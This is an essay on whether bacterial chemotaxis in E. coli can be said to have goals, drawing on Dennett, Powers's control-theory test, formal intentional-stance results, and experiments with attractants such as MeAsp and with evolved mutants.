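In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett asks what makes a pattern real. His main example is a set of six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, a program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, to make five black squares. Random noise then spoiled some of the dots. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only a few dots are wrong, sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes fewer. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full listing, whether or not anyone can come up with it.

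If nine dots are wrong, identifying each one takes about ten bits, so listing the exceptions takes about 90 bits. If 225 dots are wrong, a quarter of the picture, an efficient code can identify them all in about 730 bits, which leaves about 170 bits for stating the rule. If half the dots are wrong, listing the exceptions takes about 900 bits, and the rule no longer saves anything.

We can often leave out the exceptions. Someone who knows only that the picture shows five black squares with a quarter of the dots wrong can bet on any dot and win three times out of four. Dennett points out that scientists likewise accept some error in exchange for easier calculation when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's.

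Lee and McShea's bacteria narrowly meet Dennett's test for a real pattern, which is that the data can be described in fewer bits than a full listing takes. Listing the 26,303 moves in one band of their channel as up or down takes 26,303 bits. Knowing that 52.3% of the moves went up the gradient shortens the code by about 39 bits, less the few bits needed to state the percentage. "The cells are heading for the attractant" therefore describes a real pattern, but it is almost useless for predicting what one cell will do in the next half second and much better for predicting where a large population will gather.

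Dennett does not require the pattern to have a counterpart inside the system. He disagrees with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thought beliefs must be structures in the brain. Dennett made similar bars by scattering black dots most densely around five positions, then repeatedly placing a narrow window at random and giving all the dots inside it the majority colour. Fairly sharp edges appeared, though no step had printed ten black dots followed by ten white. Similarly, *E. coli* can have a real tendency to move towards attractant although no part of it represents the destination. The failure to find such a representation counts against Okasha's proposal but not Dennett's.

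### An observer who knows the whole mechanism

If the intentional stance is a way of saving effort, someone who knows the mechanism may not need it. Dennett discusses this using the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each step, a square with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a square with exactly three turns on or stays on, and any other square is off. This rule governs everything that happens on the grid, so the mechanism is fully known. Yet people who study the game talk about "gliders", groups of five squares that move diagonally across the grid.

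One could in principle build a chess-playing computer out of such patterns, using about ten trillion squares. Someone who knew only the rule could predict the computer's next move by calculating the state of trillions of squares over hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who also realised that the computer was trying to win at chess could work out its likely move in their head.

A critic can reply that this matters only to people who can't do the long calculation. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* gives a version of the objection in which Martians predict everything humans do from physics alone, without needing to treat us as having beliefs. Our having beliefs then seems to depend on observers with limited abilities. Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing perfectly objective patterns in human behaviour that support generalisations and predictions.

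His reply also works for the regularity in bacterial swimming. Suppose a Martian calculates every molecular collision as one cell swims up to a source of aspartate. To find out what would have happened if the first tumble had sent the cell elsewhere, the Martian would have to start again. Each calculation could be correct without showing that cells tend to reach the source from many starting points and by many routes. The Martian could discover this by comparing the results, but that would confirm that the regularity exists. The Martian might still describe the regularity without mentioning a goal.

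The argument that goal talk saves effort is weaker for *E. coli* than for people. When the philosopher Paul Churchland predicted that neuroscience would replace talk of beliefs and desires, Dennett replied that a neural account might be more accurate but far too cumbersome to use. But biologists can state the main steps of chemotaxis in a paragraph and its adaptation in one short equation, so saying that a bacterium "wants the attractant" saves them much less work than saying that a person "wants to catch the train."

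Dennett also accepts that two observers may find different patterns in the same behaviour. He imagines Brown and Jones, who attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both usually predict her behaviour correctly. When their predictions differ, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, and each dismisses his own mistakes as noise. If neither can improve his account by studying these mistakes, Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which beliefs are really Ella's. They would then have to choose between the accounts on practical grounds.

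## Whether the facts settle which goal a bacterium has

Ella's behaviour is complicated enough for Brown and Jones to explain it in different ways. A bacterium's behaviour is much simpler, and biologists understand its mechanism far better, so one might expect the facts to settle what the bacterium is trying to reach.

The chemical MeAsp (alpha-methylaspartate) makes a good test. It is aspartate with an extra methyl group, and it binds to the same receptor, Tar, so *E. coli* climbs a gradient of it. But the cell cannot metabolise MeAsp, meaning that it cannot break it down for energy or materials. In a gradient of aspartate, a cell that climbs meets more attractant, gets more food and presumably improves its chances of survival. In a gradient of MeAsp, it only meets more attractant. Four candidates for its goal then come apart:

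| Candidate goal | Who would choose it | What happens in MeAsp |
|---|---|---|
| More attractant | Those who measure persistence and plasticity | The cell succeeds |
| Restored receptor activity | Those who define feedback by a margin of error | The cell succeeds once the concentration stops changing |
| Food | Those who look to selected effects, if selection favoured earlier swimmers for finding food | The cell fails |
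| Survival | Those who look to self-maintenance | The climb does not help |

Building the motility system and turning the flagella take up to several percent of an *E. coli* cell's protein and energy, according to Colin and colleagues. The cell in MeAsp uses these resources to climb but gets no food. Whether its behaviour is a success, a failure or a waste therefore depends on which candidate goal we choose.

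### Attraction without food

Before the late 1960s, the evidence had not ruled out that bacteria responded to the benefit of a chemical rather than to the chemical itself. For example, a cell might swim differently because it had just gained energy from a sugar. If so, the case for calling food the goal would be much stronger, because feeding would guide the swimming.

In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler published experiments that ruled out the idea that *E. coli*'s attraction to chemicals depends on metabolising them, at least for several attractants. His main method was to dip a thin tube of a chemical into a suspension of the bacteria and wait for cells to swim inside. To count the cells that entered, researchers grow them into colonies, according to the University of Utah's *An overview of E. coli chemotaxis*. If attraction depended on metabolism, a chemical that the cells could not metabolise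 should not attract them.

Adler found that *E. coli* does not need to metabolise a chemical to be attracted to it. Close chemical relatives of the sugar galactose attracted the cells even when the cells could hardly metabolise them, and mutants that could no longer metabolise galactose still swam towards it. The cells also responded to an attractant when they already had another chemical to feed on, so a shortage of energy did not explain the response. Some chemicals that *E. coli* metabolises well did not attract it, and some mutants metabolised a sugar normally but no longer swam towards it. Adler concluded that the cells detect the attractants themselves, through what he called chemoreceptors.

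These results show that food value does not trigger the response to galactose, but a receptor for galactose could still have spread because galactose is usually worth eating. Colin and colleagues report good evidence for a link between chemotaxis and food value. Within a class of chemicals, the strongest attractants tend to be those the bacteria prefer to consume, and bacteria that have acquired the ability to metabolise a pollutant also seem to have evolved chemotaxis towards it.

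*Chemotaxis of Escherichia coli to major hormones and polyamines* reports that *E. coli* cells drifted more weakly towards aspartate, which nourishes them, than cells in earlier experiments had drifted towards MeAsp, which is useless to them. The difference may be weak evidence that MeAsp attracts them more, because cells use up aspartate, which can flatten the gradient they are climbing.

Adler's result does not hold for every bacterium. In *Chemotactic signalling in Rhodobacter sphaeroides requires metabolism of attractants*, Poole, Smith and Armitage compared the amino acid alanine with a similar compound that *Rhodobacter sphaeroides* takes up by the same route but does not metabolise. The bacteria swam towards alanine and ignored the other compound. Unrelated chemicals that the cells could metabolise also interfered with the response to alanine, which suggests that the signal comes from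 a metabolic product that these chemicals share with alanine. So "it is looking for food" explains why *Rhodobacter* responds differently to the two compounds, while "it is looking for alanine-like molecules" does not. *E. coli* also responds to some conditions through their effect on its metabolism, though it does not respond to aspartate or MeAsp in this way.

### When the cue is not the benefit

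Larry Wright's plankton track light, but they probably benefit because doing so helps them escape predators. In a lit tank with no fish, they would keep tracking the light and gain nothing, much as *E. coli* does in MeAsp.

The comparison is imperfect, because light and predators only occur together, whereas aspartate is itself food. This matters because, as Okasha shows, if a behaviour leads to one result and that result leads to another that helps the organism, both results help it. For *E. coli* in aspartate, the chain might run from swimming to more aspartate around the cell, then to more uptake, faster growth and more descendants. Selection favoured every link. Okasha says that picking one link as *the* function is partly a matter of convention, and that the same is probably true of *the* goal. Someone who relies on selected effects can reject MeAsp as the goal, since nothing suggests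 that it ever fed the cell's ancestors, but still has at least four links to choose from.

*Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium, is more like the plankton. Colin and colleagues report that it seems to follow amino acids and ethanol as signs of a plant root or decaying matter nearby, rather than for their value as food. An observer therefore could not assume that the bacterium's goal was whatever it was swimming towards.

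In 1986 the philosopher Fred Dretske discussed a case in which following the cue does harm. Some aquatic bacteria contain chains of magnetic crystals that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field like compass needles. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes down towards the north, so a bacterium that swims north also swims down, away from surface water whose oxygen would poison it. But if someone holds a bar magnet the wrong way round nearby, the bacterium follows the magnet's field up into the harmful water.

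Whether the bacterium has made a mistake depends on its goal. If it aims at oxygen-poor water or at magnetic north, the magnet has misled it. If it aims only to follow the field around it, it has made no mistake. Its path and its crystals are the same on all three readings. Dretske was concerned with what such a sensor represents, but the same problem arises for goals.

These bacteria also respond to oxygen, which helps somewhat in deciding which goal they have. Colin and colleagues describe how the bacteria combine this response with their magnetic alignment to stay in a layer of water or sediment with a little oxygen. In the laboratory, high oxygen makes northern bacteria swim north. This is some reason to think the goal is a suitable oxygen level rather than the magnetic field, since the cell responds to its oxygen level and the field only gives it a direction. Researchers have also found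 bacteria in a Massachusetts pond that respond to high oxygen by swimming south, which should take them upward. We would need to know whether this harms them before calling it a mistake.

### Disturbing a candidate variable

One way to choose between candidate goals is to interfere with each and see how the system responds. William Powers, an American control theorist, developed this idea into an experimental method he called the test for the controlled quantity, which he described in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978).

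In Powers's demonstration, a person watched four cursors (bars of light) on a screen. A computer pushed each cursor up and down at random, independently of the others. The person had a single handle, which moved two cursors one way and the other two the opposite way. Powers asked the person to choose one cursor and hold it steady. Someone who watched only the handle could not tell which cursor the person had chosen, because every handle movement affected all four.

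To find out, Powers compared how much each cursor moved with how much it would have moved if the handle's movements were unrelated to the disturbances. Suppose the computer's disturbances alone would give a cursor a variance of 100, and the handle's movements alone another 100. If the two were unrelated, the variances would add up to 200. If the cursor's actual variance is 2, the handle must have been cancelling the disturbances. Powers's measure of control was zero for no control and negative for control. It was typically between −4 and −9 for the chosen cursor, and close to zero for the others when the run was long enough.

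A system can control only what it senses, so hiding the controlled variable should end the control. As a further check, he covered the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard, and the person could no longer hold it steady. Covering the other cursors made no difference.

Receptor activity in *E. coli* passes Powers's test, because methylation cancels the effect of added aspartate or MeAsp. The cell also senses this activity, in the limited sense that CheB acts only on active receptors. Removing that preference would be like blocking the sensing with cardboard, because activity would then stay low after either was added.

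*E. coli* does not behave as if its goal were to keep the concentration of attractant around it steady. If an experimenter doubled the concentration of the attractant MeAsp throughout a dish, a cell with that goal would head for wherever there was less. *E. coli* instead swims for longer between tumbles for a while, then returns to its usual behaviour at the new concentration.

The loop through the environment does not control the rate at which the concentration rises, even if we assume a target so high that the cell never reaches it. The cell does tumble sooner when the rate drops, but to pass the test it would have to cancel most of a disturbance. Suppose a cell drifts up a gradient at 1 micrometre per second, which raises the concentration around it by 0.1% per second. An experimenter then dilutes the whole dish so that the concentration everywhere falls by 0.5% per second. To make up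 the loss, the cell would have to drift up the gradient several times faster. Nothing in the pathway would make it do so, and its more frequent tumbles would probably slow it down.

Food is more clearly ruled out as a candidate for the goal, at least over the minutes in which chemotaxis works. An experimenter could replace aspartate with MeAsp, which the bacterium can't use as food, at a concentration that has the same effect on the receptors. The food would be gone, but nothing in the pathway from Tar to the motors would detect the loss.

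Food is a more plausible goal over longer periods. According to Colin and colleagues, *E. coli* makes more of its motility machinery when it grows on poor carbon sources and less when it grows on rich ones. Poor feeding thus leads to more searching, which may improve feeding. This looks like another feedback loop, whose variable is something close to food, but other experiments would have to show whether it holds food intake near any particular level.

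Powers's method partly answers Richard Taylor's charge that observers bring in their own purposes. The result for Tar counts against saying that the cell is after food, even though many of us would like to say so. But the investigator still has to think of the right candidate. In another of Powers's experiments, people kept two cursors level with each other while both wandered up and down the screen. Anyone who tested each cursor separately might have concluded that the person was controlling nothing. Powers counted at least 16 aspects of the display that a person could control, one at a time, with a single handle.

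It is harder to say whether a controlled variable is the same thing as a goal. Powers thought that at least the value at which a system holds the variable is a goal, and wrote that "another name for a natural reference signal is purpose." On his view, only effects that change a control system's inputs can matter to it, and the rest are side effects that interest an observer. That is reasonable for a controller, but a cell is more than its controllers, and running out of food matters to *E. coli* whether or not Tar detects it.

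Some evidence also suggests that steady receptor activity is a means to climbing gradients rather than the goal itself. *E. coli* does not adapt precisely to serine in some circumstances, and *The Role of Adaptation in Bacterial Speed Races* reports that this did not impair its climbing. The cells climbed gradients of serine faster than gradients of aspartate with the same slope, though they also differ in how sensitive they are to the two chemicals. *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network* describes a more drastic case, in which strains that had lost CheR then evolved in the laboratory. Three of four such lines spread up a gradient of serine about as efficiently as normal cells. If these cells had a goal, it was presumably not one that depends on CheR. But the argument is not decisive, since mutants without either CheR or CheB climb very poorly,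 and a system can fail to reach one goal while reaching another.

### One machine with two goals

So far the evidence has come from experiments on what the cell does. Even a complete description of how the cell works might not narrow its possible goals to one. Results from several mathematicians and cognitive scientists suggest that, for simple machines, such a description usually does not.

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask when someone who knows how a system works can treat it as a rational agent. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which a decision-maker tries to earn rewards in a world it cannot observe directly. Biehl and Virgo model the system as a machine whose internal state determines its output and changes, possibly at random, with each input.

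The interpreter supplies everything else: an imagined world, a rule for how the machine's actions change that world and produce its inputs, and a set of rewards. Each internal state then stands for a belief about the imagined world. The interpretation is acceptable if it meets two conditions:

1. Whenever an input changes the machine's state, the belief changes as Bayes's rule requires, given that input.
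2. In every state, the output is the action that earns the most reward on average, given the belief.

A very crude bacterium can serve as an example. Its whole mechanism consists of two states, Run and Tumble, and a rule for which one it enters. It runs in the first state and tumbles in the second. At each step it receives the signal "up" or "down". The signal "up" puts it into Run, and "down" puts it into Tumble.

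Suppose first that the machine's goal is attractant. In the imagined world, its heading is good if it points towards more attractant and bad otherwise. Running keeps the heading the same nine times in ten, and tumbling gives a good heading half the time. Whenever a step ends with a good heading, the signal is "up" and the machine gets one point.

Run then stands for certainty that the heading is good, and Tumble for certainty that it is bad. Since the signal reveals the heading, these beliefs change as Bayes's rule requires. The machine also takes the best available action in each state. With a good heading, running has a 90% chance of earning the next point and tumbling has a 50% chance. With a bad heading, running has a 10% chance, so tumbling is better. A good heading also improves the machine's later prospects, so looking further ahead does not change which action is best.

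Now suppose that the machine's goal is food, and imagine a world where food always increases where attractant does. The machine earns a point for each step that ends with it heading towards food. The probabilities are the same as before, so the same actions are best. The machine therefore fits both goals, and we could not find out which one it has by examining its two states more closely.

Reaching food and reaching attractant are different goals because they differ in what counts as success, and the link between attractant and food does not have to be perfect. Suppose food lies ahead after 80% of "up" signals and 10% of "down" signals, so that Run now stands for 80% confidence that food lies ahead and Tumble for 10%. Suppose also that running produces an "up" 90% of the time if food lies ahead and 10% of the time if it does not. From Run, the chance that running produces an "up" is 0.8 ×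 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. From Tumble, it is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. Tumbling gives a 50% chance of an "up" from either state, so the machine should still run in Run and tumble in Tumble.

Putting the machine in a gradient of MeAsp would not help us choose between the two interpretations. If we interpret it as wanting attractant, its beliefs are true and it succeeds, whereas if we interpret it as wanting food, it keeps wrongly believing that food is probably ahead. Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent with one another and with the inputs, but not to be correct, so both interpretations remain acceptable. They propose to define an agent as a system *together with* an interpretation, so our machine would be part of two agents.

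They chose these conditions for precision and say they are not especially realistic for living organisms. Exact updating by Bayes's rule, in particular, would be difficult for a cell with a few hundred molecules of CheR. The example therefore does not prove that *E. coli* has two goals, but it does show that knowing every state of a machine, and every rule by which it changes state, is not always enough to determine its goal.

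McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, leave out a system's internal states and consider only how its outputs depend on its inputs. They imagine a theorist who knows what the system would do given any series of inputs. The theorist looks for an environment and a "success" event for which the system's behaviour maximises the chance that success happens at least once. Like Dennett, they regard such an interpretation as an optional way of looking at a system, and they say a system usually has more than one.

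McGregor, timorl and Virgo also prove that every system has at least one goal for which its behaviour is optimal. That goal can be trivial. If success is certain whatever happens, a stone does as well as anything could. One might try to exclude such cases by requiring a goal for which the system's behaviour is the *only* best behaviour. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they prove that a system meets this requirement if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that its outputs involve no chance.

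Every deterministic system is the unique best solution for some goal, as a contrived example shows. An examiner feeds a machine random inputs and secretly picks one step, which could be any step. The machine succeeds if, on that step, it does exactly what our two-state machine would have done. Our machine is certain to succeed, and anything that might behave differently risks failure. But we learn nothing about what the machine is for from a goal of behaving exactly as it does. McGregor and colleagues point out that a deterministic system is generally the unique best solution for many goals, not just one.

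*E. coli* is not deterministic, since chance affects when it tumbles and which way it then faces. By the theorem, there is no goal for which its exact behaviour is uniquely best among all possible behaviours. This could change if we compared the cell only with systems that share its limits. McGregor and colleagues give an example in which random choice is uniquely best for a decision-maker without memory. Perhaps random turns are similarly the best a cell can do when it is too small to sense direction. To decide this, we would have to choose which limits to include and which goal to assume the cell is pursuing.

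Biologists have already found a goal for which the cell's behaviour looks nearly ideal. Colin and colleagues cite a calculation in which the response of *E. coli* maximises its lowest nutrient uptake across all the gradients it might meet. The fit is impressive, and nobody contrived the goal to produce it. But if uptake depends only on the concentration around the cell, the same mathematics would fit a cell whose goal was to maximise its guaranteed contact with attractant.

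An extra sensor could rule out some of these interpretations. If the two-state machine also detected whether it had been feeding, and stopped responding to attractants that never fed it, its behaviour would no longer fit the simple goal of reaching attractants. *Rhodobacter* comes closer to this than *E. coli* does. Even so, its goal might be food or only whatever product of alanine its signalling depends on, and telling these apart would require a chemical that provides one without the other.

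We could also require the imagined world to match the one where the bacterium normally lives. That would exclude the examiner and many other inventions. It would not tell us whether a cell following aspartate has attractant or food as its goal, because outside the laboratory a cell that finds more aspartate has found more food. The two goals lead to different predictions only with an unusual chemical such as MeAsp, and there the choice between them depends on what we want to know. If we say the cells are heading for more attractant, we correctly predict that they will keep swimming up a MeAsp gradient, whereas if we say they are heading for food, we would expect them to stop. But to explain why *E. coli* has a receptor for aspartate at all, we will probably need to mention food, or something further along the chain.

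## Whether a known mechanism leaves anything for a goal to explain

Suppose an *E. coli* cell in an aspartate gradient runs for four seconds instead of its usual two. The pathway from the receptors to the motors explains the longer run. If that explanation includes everything the length of the run depended on, it is hard to see what "in order to reach the aspartate" could add. The goal seems to be either another name for the mechanism or an extra cause that makes no difference to the run.

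The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor took this threat more seriously than most defenders of purpose. In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), he treated explanation by purpose as a definite kind of explanation that might turn out not to apply to animals or even to people.

### Laws about what a goal requires

A teleological law, as Charles Taylor understood it, explains an event by the fact that a goal requires it. Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, calls an animal *A/G* if its situation and makeup are such that doing *A* would soon bring about *G*. The law is that the animal does *A* whenever it is *A/G* and able to do *A*. An animal with the goal of eating will kill when killing would lead to eating, and climb when climbing would. Being *A/G* is a fact about the animal and its surroundings at the time, so the law does not make a later event the cause of an earlier one.

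No real animal obeys such a law without exception. Bennett says he could always set things up so that an animal got its food only if it lay down and stood up three times in quick succession. The animal would not do this unless something informed it of the arrangement. He therefore changes the law so that the animal does *A* when it "registers" that it is *A/G*. He counts beliefs as one kind of registration, but simpler animals might register things without having beliefs.

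Charles Taylor held that behaviour is purposive only if the teleological laws it fits are basic, meaning that no deeper laws explain why they hold without mentioning goals. A homing torpedo's behaviour might fit a teleological law, but it would not be purposive in this sense, because an engineer could explain why the law holds by describing the torpedo's circuits. Taylor regarded it as an empirical question whether the behaviour of animals and people is purposive. He argued that the behaviourist psychologists of his time had failed to explain human behaviour without purposes, but he did not think the evidence settled the question.

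*E. coli* fails his test. The law would be that the cell keeps running when running would bring it more attractant. The receptors, CheY and the methyl groups explain why this is true in some cases and false in others. Researchers can fix a cell to a glass slide by one of its flagella, so that the motor spins the body instead of driving it forward. When they add attractant, the motor turns counterclockwise for longer, just as it would in a free cell. The response depends on the rise in concentration, whether or not running would bring about a further rise.

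A rigged situation like Bennett's would show the failure more clearly. An experimenter could follow one swimming cell and release a little aspartate near it each time it tumbles. Tumbling would then be how the cell gets aspartate. But each release would make the cell tumble less for a while, so the cell would reduce its own supply.

The physiologist Denis Noble published a critique of Charles Taylor's book in 1967, and the philosopher D. H. Mellor raised objections in 1968. Noble describes his critique in *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour* (2022). He thought Taylor's defence of teleological explanation required behaviour to differ in some cases where nothing in the nervous system did. If an animal climbs a tree when there is food in it and stays on the ground when there isn't, a physiologist would expect its nerves to be in different states in the two cases, and could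 then explain the climbing by the state of the nerves without mentioning the food.

Charles Taylor replied that he did not need such a gap. Each behaviour in a series might have its own neural event, and yet only the behaviours might form a pattern that explains anything. For example, an animal might get food by climbing, digging and swimming, and the neural events behind these activities might have nothing in common except that they all lead to food. Noble answered that this made the validity of teleological explanation a conceptual question, since both sides now expected the same findings from physiology.

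Charles Taylor's answer seems right about gaps, but experiments can still show whether the E's form a pattern of their own, and in *E. coli* they do. Aspartate and serine act on different receptors, but a rise in either lowers the activity of CheA, and the pathway from CheA to the motor is the same. Taylor's answer might help with an animal that has many ways of getting food, but it does not help much with a bacterium that has only one.

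### Two explanations of the same movement

Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, drew the more drastic conclusion that people's intentions would explain none of their movements if a future theory of the nervous system gave sufficient causes for them all. He imagined a man who climbs a ladder to fetch his hat from a roof. Given such a theory, Malcolm argued, the man would have climbed the ladder in exactly the same way even if he had not intended to get his hat.

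Malcolm rejects the view that the intention still explains the climb, but less fundamentally. Suppose that going without food for a certain time always makes people hungry, but only because their tissues become short of nourishment. The link between fasting and hunger then depends on the link between undernourished tissues and hunger, and we could discover conditions in which it fails. Malcolm contrasts this with the principle that a man who wants his hat, believes he must climb to get it and meets no obstacle of any kind will climb. If he stayed on the ground, we would say he didn't really want the hat. The principle is true because of what "want" means, so no discovery about nerves could explain why it holds. A complete theory of the nervous system could only show that the principle applies to nobody. Malcolm cites Charles Taylor for the point that such principles do not depend on more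 basic laws.

Much of this argument depends on the claim that the man would have climbed even without intending to. If his intention is a state of his brain, then without it his brain would have been different, and he might have stayed on the ground. Malcolm considered this objection and dismissed the identity as meaningless, partly because nobody could discover an intention at some location in the brain. That reason is doubtful, since one can accept the identity without expecting to recognize an intention by looking at the brain.

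The argument is weaker still for bacteria. If having attractant as a goal means only that a cell is built so that it drifts towards attractant, then a cell without the goal would have to be built differently, and its run would probably have been shorter. Malcolm objected to defining a man's intentions by his behaviour because no one can list everything that might stop him from acting, which includes other desires, such as the wish not to look ridiculous on a ladder. The things that can stop a bacterium from climbing a gradient, such as flowing water or the loss of CheB, do not include desires. So his argument does not show that the mechanism rules out a goal in *E. coli*. But a goal defined this way only describes what the mechanism tends to do, and it is still unclear what that description explains.

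A common view is that explanations by mechanism and by goal answer different questions and so cannot compete. The philosopher Kathy Wilkes, whom Noble quotes, wrote that she found it increasingly hard to think of any real case where the two kinds of explanation compete over the same thing. The squid's giant nerve fibre is a good example for her view. J. Z. Young discovered the fibre, and Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used it to develop a mathematical model of the nerve impulse. Noble reports that when they won the Nobel Prize for this work, Young said it was a bit like giving a prize to the typewriter instead of the author.

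The model implies that thick fibres carry impulses faster than thin ones, so it helps explain how a squid reacts so quickly. It does not explain why squid have such a thick fibre when octopuses do not. That is a separate question about the fibre's function, and Young's answer was that the fibre triggers a jet of water that carries the squid away from predators. "Why did this run last four seconds?" is harder to separate into a question about mechanism and a question about purpose. Malcolm thought that the two kinds of explanation conflict when people offer both for the same occurrence, and a purpose does look superfluous for a single run.

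In *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, Koons (1998) tries to make the purpose part of the cause. He uses a version of Wright's formula, which he also traces to Charles Taylor. On this version, a long run would happen partly because long runs tend to lead to attractant. Ruth Millikan asked how a truth about what a thing does now could cause anything now, and said that only past instances could. Koons answers that a tendency is a timeless fact about how the world works, and that such facts can help cause particular events.

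Even if that is right, the cell on the glass slide is a problem for applying the formula to single runs. Its motor still responds to attractant, although turning counterclockwise no longer tends to take the cell anywhere. The tendency of long runs to lead to attractant can explain why there are cells with this kind of response, but not why a particular cell responds on a particular occasion.

The formula also covers too much, as Boorse showed with his leaking gas hose. Koons gives examples from nature. Ice in a crack in a rock keeps the crack open, which is why the ice is there. A fast stream keeps its channel clear of silt, and it flows fast because the channel is clear. To exclude these cases, Koons requires that a thing's functions mostly support one another, and that this mutual support help explain why things of that kind exist. His account, too, therefore relies partly on where organisms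 come from.

Bennett offers a more practical rule for choosing between the explanations. Suppose an animal seems to have the goal of escaping from leopards, but researchers discover that every case they have seen consists of a certain muscle movement, which a chemically definable smell always triggers. They should drop the goal, because a simpler rule that uses more widely applicable concepts explains the same behaviour. If the animal also responds to the sight of a leopard or to another animal's alarm call, and climbs, freezes or runs as the situation requires, no single rule about a smell and a movement will cover its behaviour. The goal is then worth keeping because it groups together cases that would otherwise seem unrelated, even if each of them has a complete mechanical explanation.

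By this standard, we don't need a goal to explain the behavior of a single *E. coli* cell. The rule that a fall in CheA activity delays tumbling applies to free cells, cells fixed to glass and cells in MeAsp, which *E. coli* cannot use as food. An explanation based on the goal of reaching food applies to only some of these. But Bennett's rule could lead to a different answer for a larger class of cases, such as several species of bacteria with different pathways.

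### A short description with no goal in it

Someone might defend the goal on the grounds that it summarises a real pattern more briefly than the reactions do. But physicists have a brief description of the same pattern that does not mention a goal. They treat a population of swimming cells as something that drifts and spreads. Let *ρ* be the density of cells at position *x* along a channel, *v* their average drift speed up the gradient, and *D* a diffusion coefficient, which measures how quickly random swimming spreads them out. The net flow of cells past any point is:

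flow = vρ − D·dρ/dx

Drift carries cells up the gradient, and random swimming carries them from crowded places to emptier ones. If a wall closes the upper end of the channel, cells pile up against it until the two effects cancel and the net flow is zero. The density then follows:

ρ(x) = ρ(0)·exp(vx/D)

If *v* is 2 micrometres per second and *D* is 200 square micrometres per second, for example, the density increases by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, every 100 micrometres towards the wall. These two values alone are enough to predict that there are about 20 times as many cells near the wall as 300 micrometres away.

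The same formula describes tiny grains settling in a jar of water. The grains sink slowly while collisions with water molecules scatter them, and eventually their density falls off exponentially with height. In 1908 the physicist Jean Perrin counted such grains under a microscope and used the result to estimate the number of molecules in a given amount of matter. Nobody would say that the grains were trying to reach the bottom, yet the same equation fits both them and the bacteria. The fact that a description is short is therefore no reason to think that it describes a goal.

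A defender of goals could answer that the equation takes *v* as given, whereas "they are heading for the attractant" tells us that the cells will turn up at the other end if we move the attractant there. That is a real advantage over a bare value of *v*. But a slightly longer equation, of the kind that Evelyn Keller and Lee Segel published in the early 1970s, has the same advantage. In one version, the drift speed is proportional to the relative change in concentration per unit of distance:

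v = χ·(1/c)·dc/dx

Here *c* is the concentration of attractant and *χ* is a measured coefficient. Reversing the gradient changes the sign of *v*. If the concentration rises by 0.1% per micrometre and *v* is 2 micrometres per second, then *χ* is 2,000 square micrometres per second. With the same *χ*, a gradient half as steep would give a drift of 1 micrometre per second. The explanation "they are heading for the attractant" does not give either speed.

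The equation does not explain why *χ* is positive for aspartate and negative for a repellent. The wiring explains this for a single cell, but the explanation for the species probably lies in what happened to earlier cells that swam toward or away from these chemicals, which brings in function again. The best remaining argument for appealing to goals is that it may lead biologists to questions they would not think of from the equations and the list of reactions.

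### Similar behaviour from different parts

*Bacillus subtilis* also swims up gradients of attractant in runs and tumbles, and many of its chemotaxis proteins are close relatives of those in *E. coli*. In *Design and diversity in bacterial chemotaxis*, Rao, Kirby and Arkin (2004) asked whether the proteins work together in the same way in both species. They built a computer model of the *B. subtilis* pathway, which they believed was the first, and compared it with published models of the *E. coli* pathway.

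The chemotaxis pathway in *B. subtilis* is partly reversed from the one in *E. coli*. In *E. coli*, attractant lowers CheA activity, and phosphorylated CheY causes tumbles. In *B. subtilis*, attractant raises CheA activity, and phosphorylated CheY causes runs. The two reversals cancel, so both species tumble less when attractant increases. But *E. coli* mutants without CheY run all the time, while *B. subtilis* mutants without it tumble all the time. Someone who inferred the *B. subtilis* pathway from the similarity of the genes would predict the wrong behavior for its mutant.

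Adaptation differs too. Methyl groups on an *E. coli* receptor raise its activity, whereas in *B. subtilis* their effect depends on which site they occupy. *B. subtilis* also has two feedback loops that *E. coli* lacks, which make its control more robust in the model. Rao and colleagues still found the same basic control strategy in both, with a fast response to attractant followed by a slower return to the earlier level. They suggested that evolution had conserved this strategy more than the network structure.

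This looks like a case that Bennett's rule allows, since "tumble later when conditions improve" covers both species and no single rule about CheA does. But this shared description refers only to the cell's inputs and outputs, so it doesn't require a goal. To explain why both species behave this way, we might add that the behaviour helped their ancestors, which gives it a function. A goal of reaching food would add nothing to the comparison and might mislead, since *B. subtilis* seems to follow some chemicals as signs of something else nearby.

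*Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deleted chemotaxis genes from *E. coli*, usually one at a time, and placed the mutants on soft agar, a gel with pores that bacteria can swim through. Normal cells create gradients by consuming the nutrients around them, and they follow these gradients outward in spreading rings. The single-gene mutants hardly spread at all. The researchers then relied on natural mutations and selected for wider spreading over 30 cycles of up to 16 hours each, or several hundred generations in total.

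All the lines that lacked CheR, CheB or CheZ came to spread significantly further, but cells that lacked CheA, CheY, CheW or all the receptors did not recover. The cells without CheR improved most and reached about half the spread of normal cells. Normal cells can also evolve to spread up to 50% further under similar conditions, so a fairer comparison puts the evolved mutants at about 30% of the spread that evolved normal cells can reach.

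Without CheR, nothing adds methyl groups to the receptors, so their activity is very low and the cells rarely tumble. Seven of the eight evolved lines without CheR had mutations in Tsr, the serine receptor, and the eighth had one in Tar. The researchers think these mutations may keep the receptor more active and so help restore tumbling. Most of these lines also had CheB mutations that may weaken the protein, but none was of a kind that would destroy it.

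Cells that tumble at a moderate rate can spread through the pores at random, so wider spreading does not prove that the cells were following gradients. An earlier study had concluded that mutants of this kind might spread this way. The 2025 team therefore tested the evolved cells in gradients, in agar and in liquid, and found that they drifted in the right direction. In the line without CheR that the team studied most closely, this drift did not seem to depend on short-term adaptation, which biologists had considered a prerequisite for chemotaxis.

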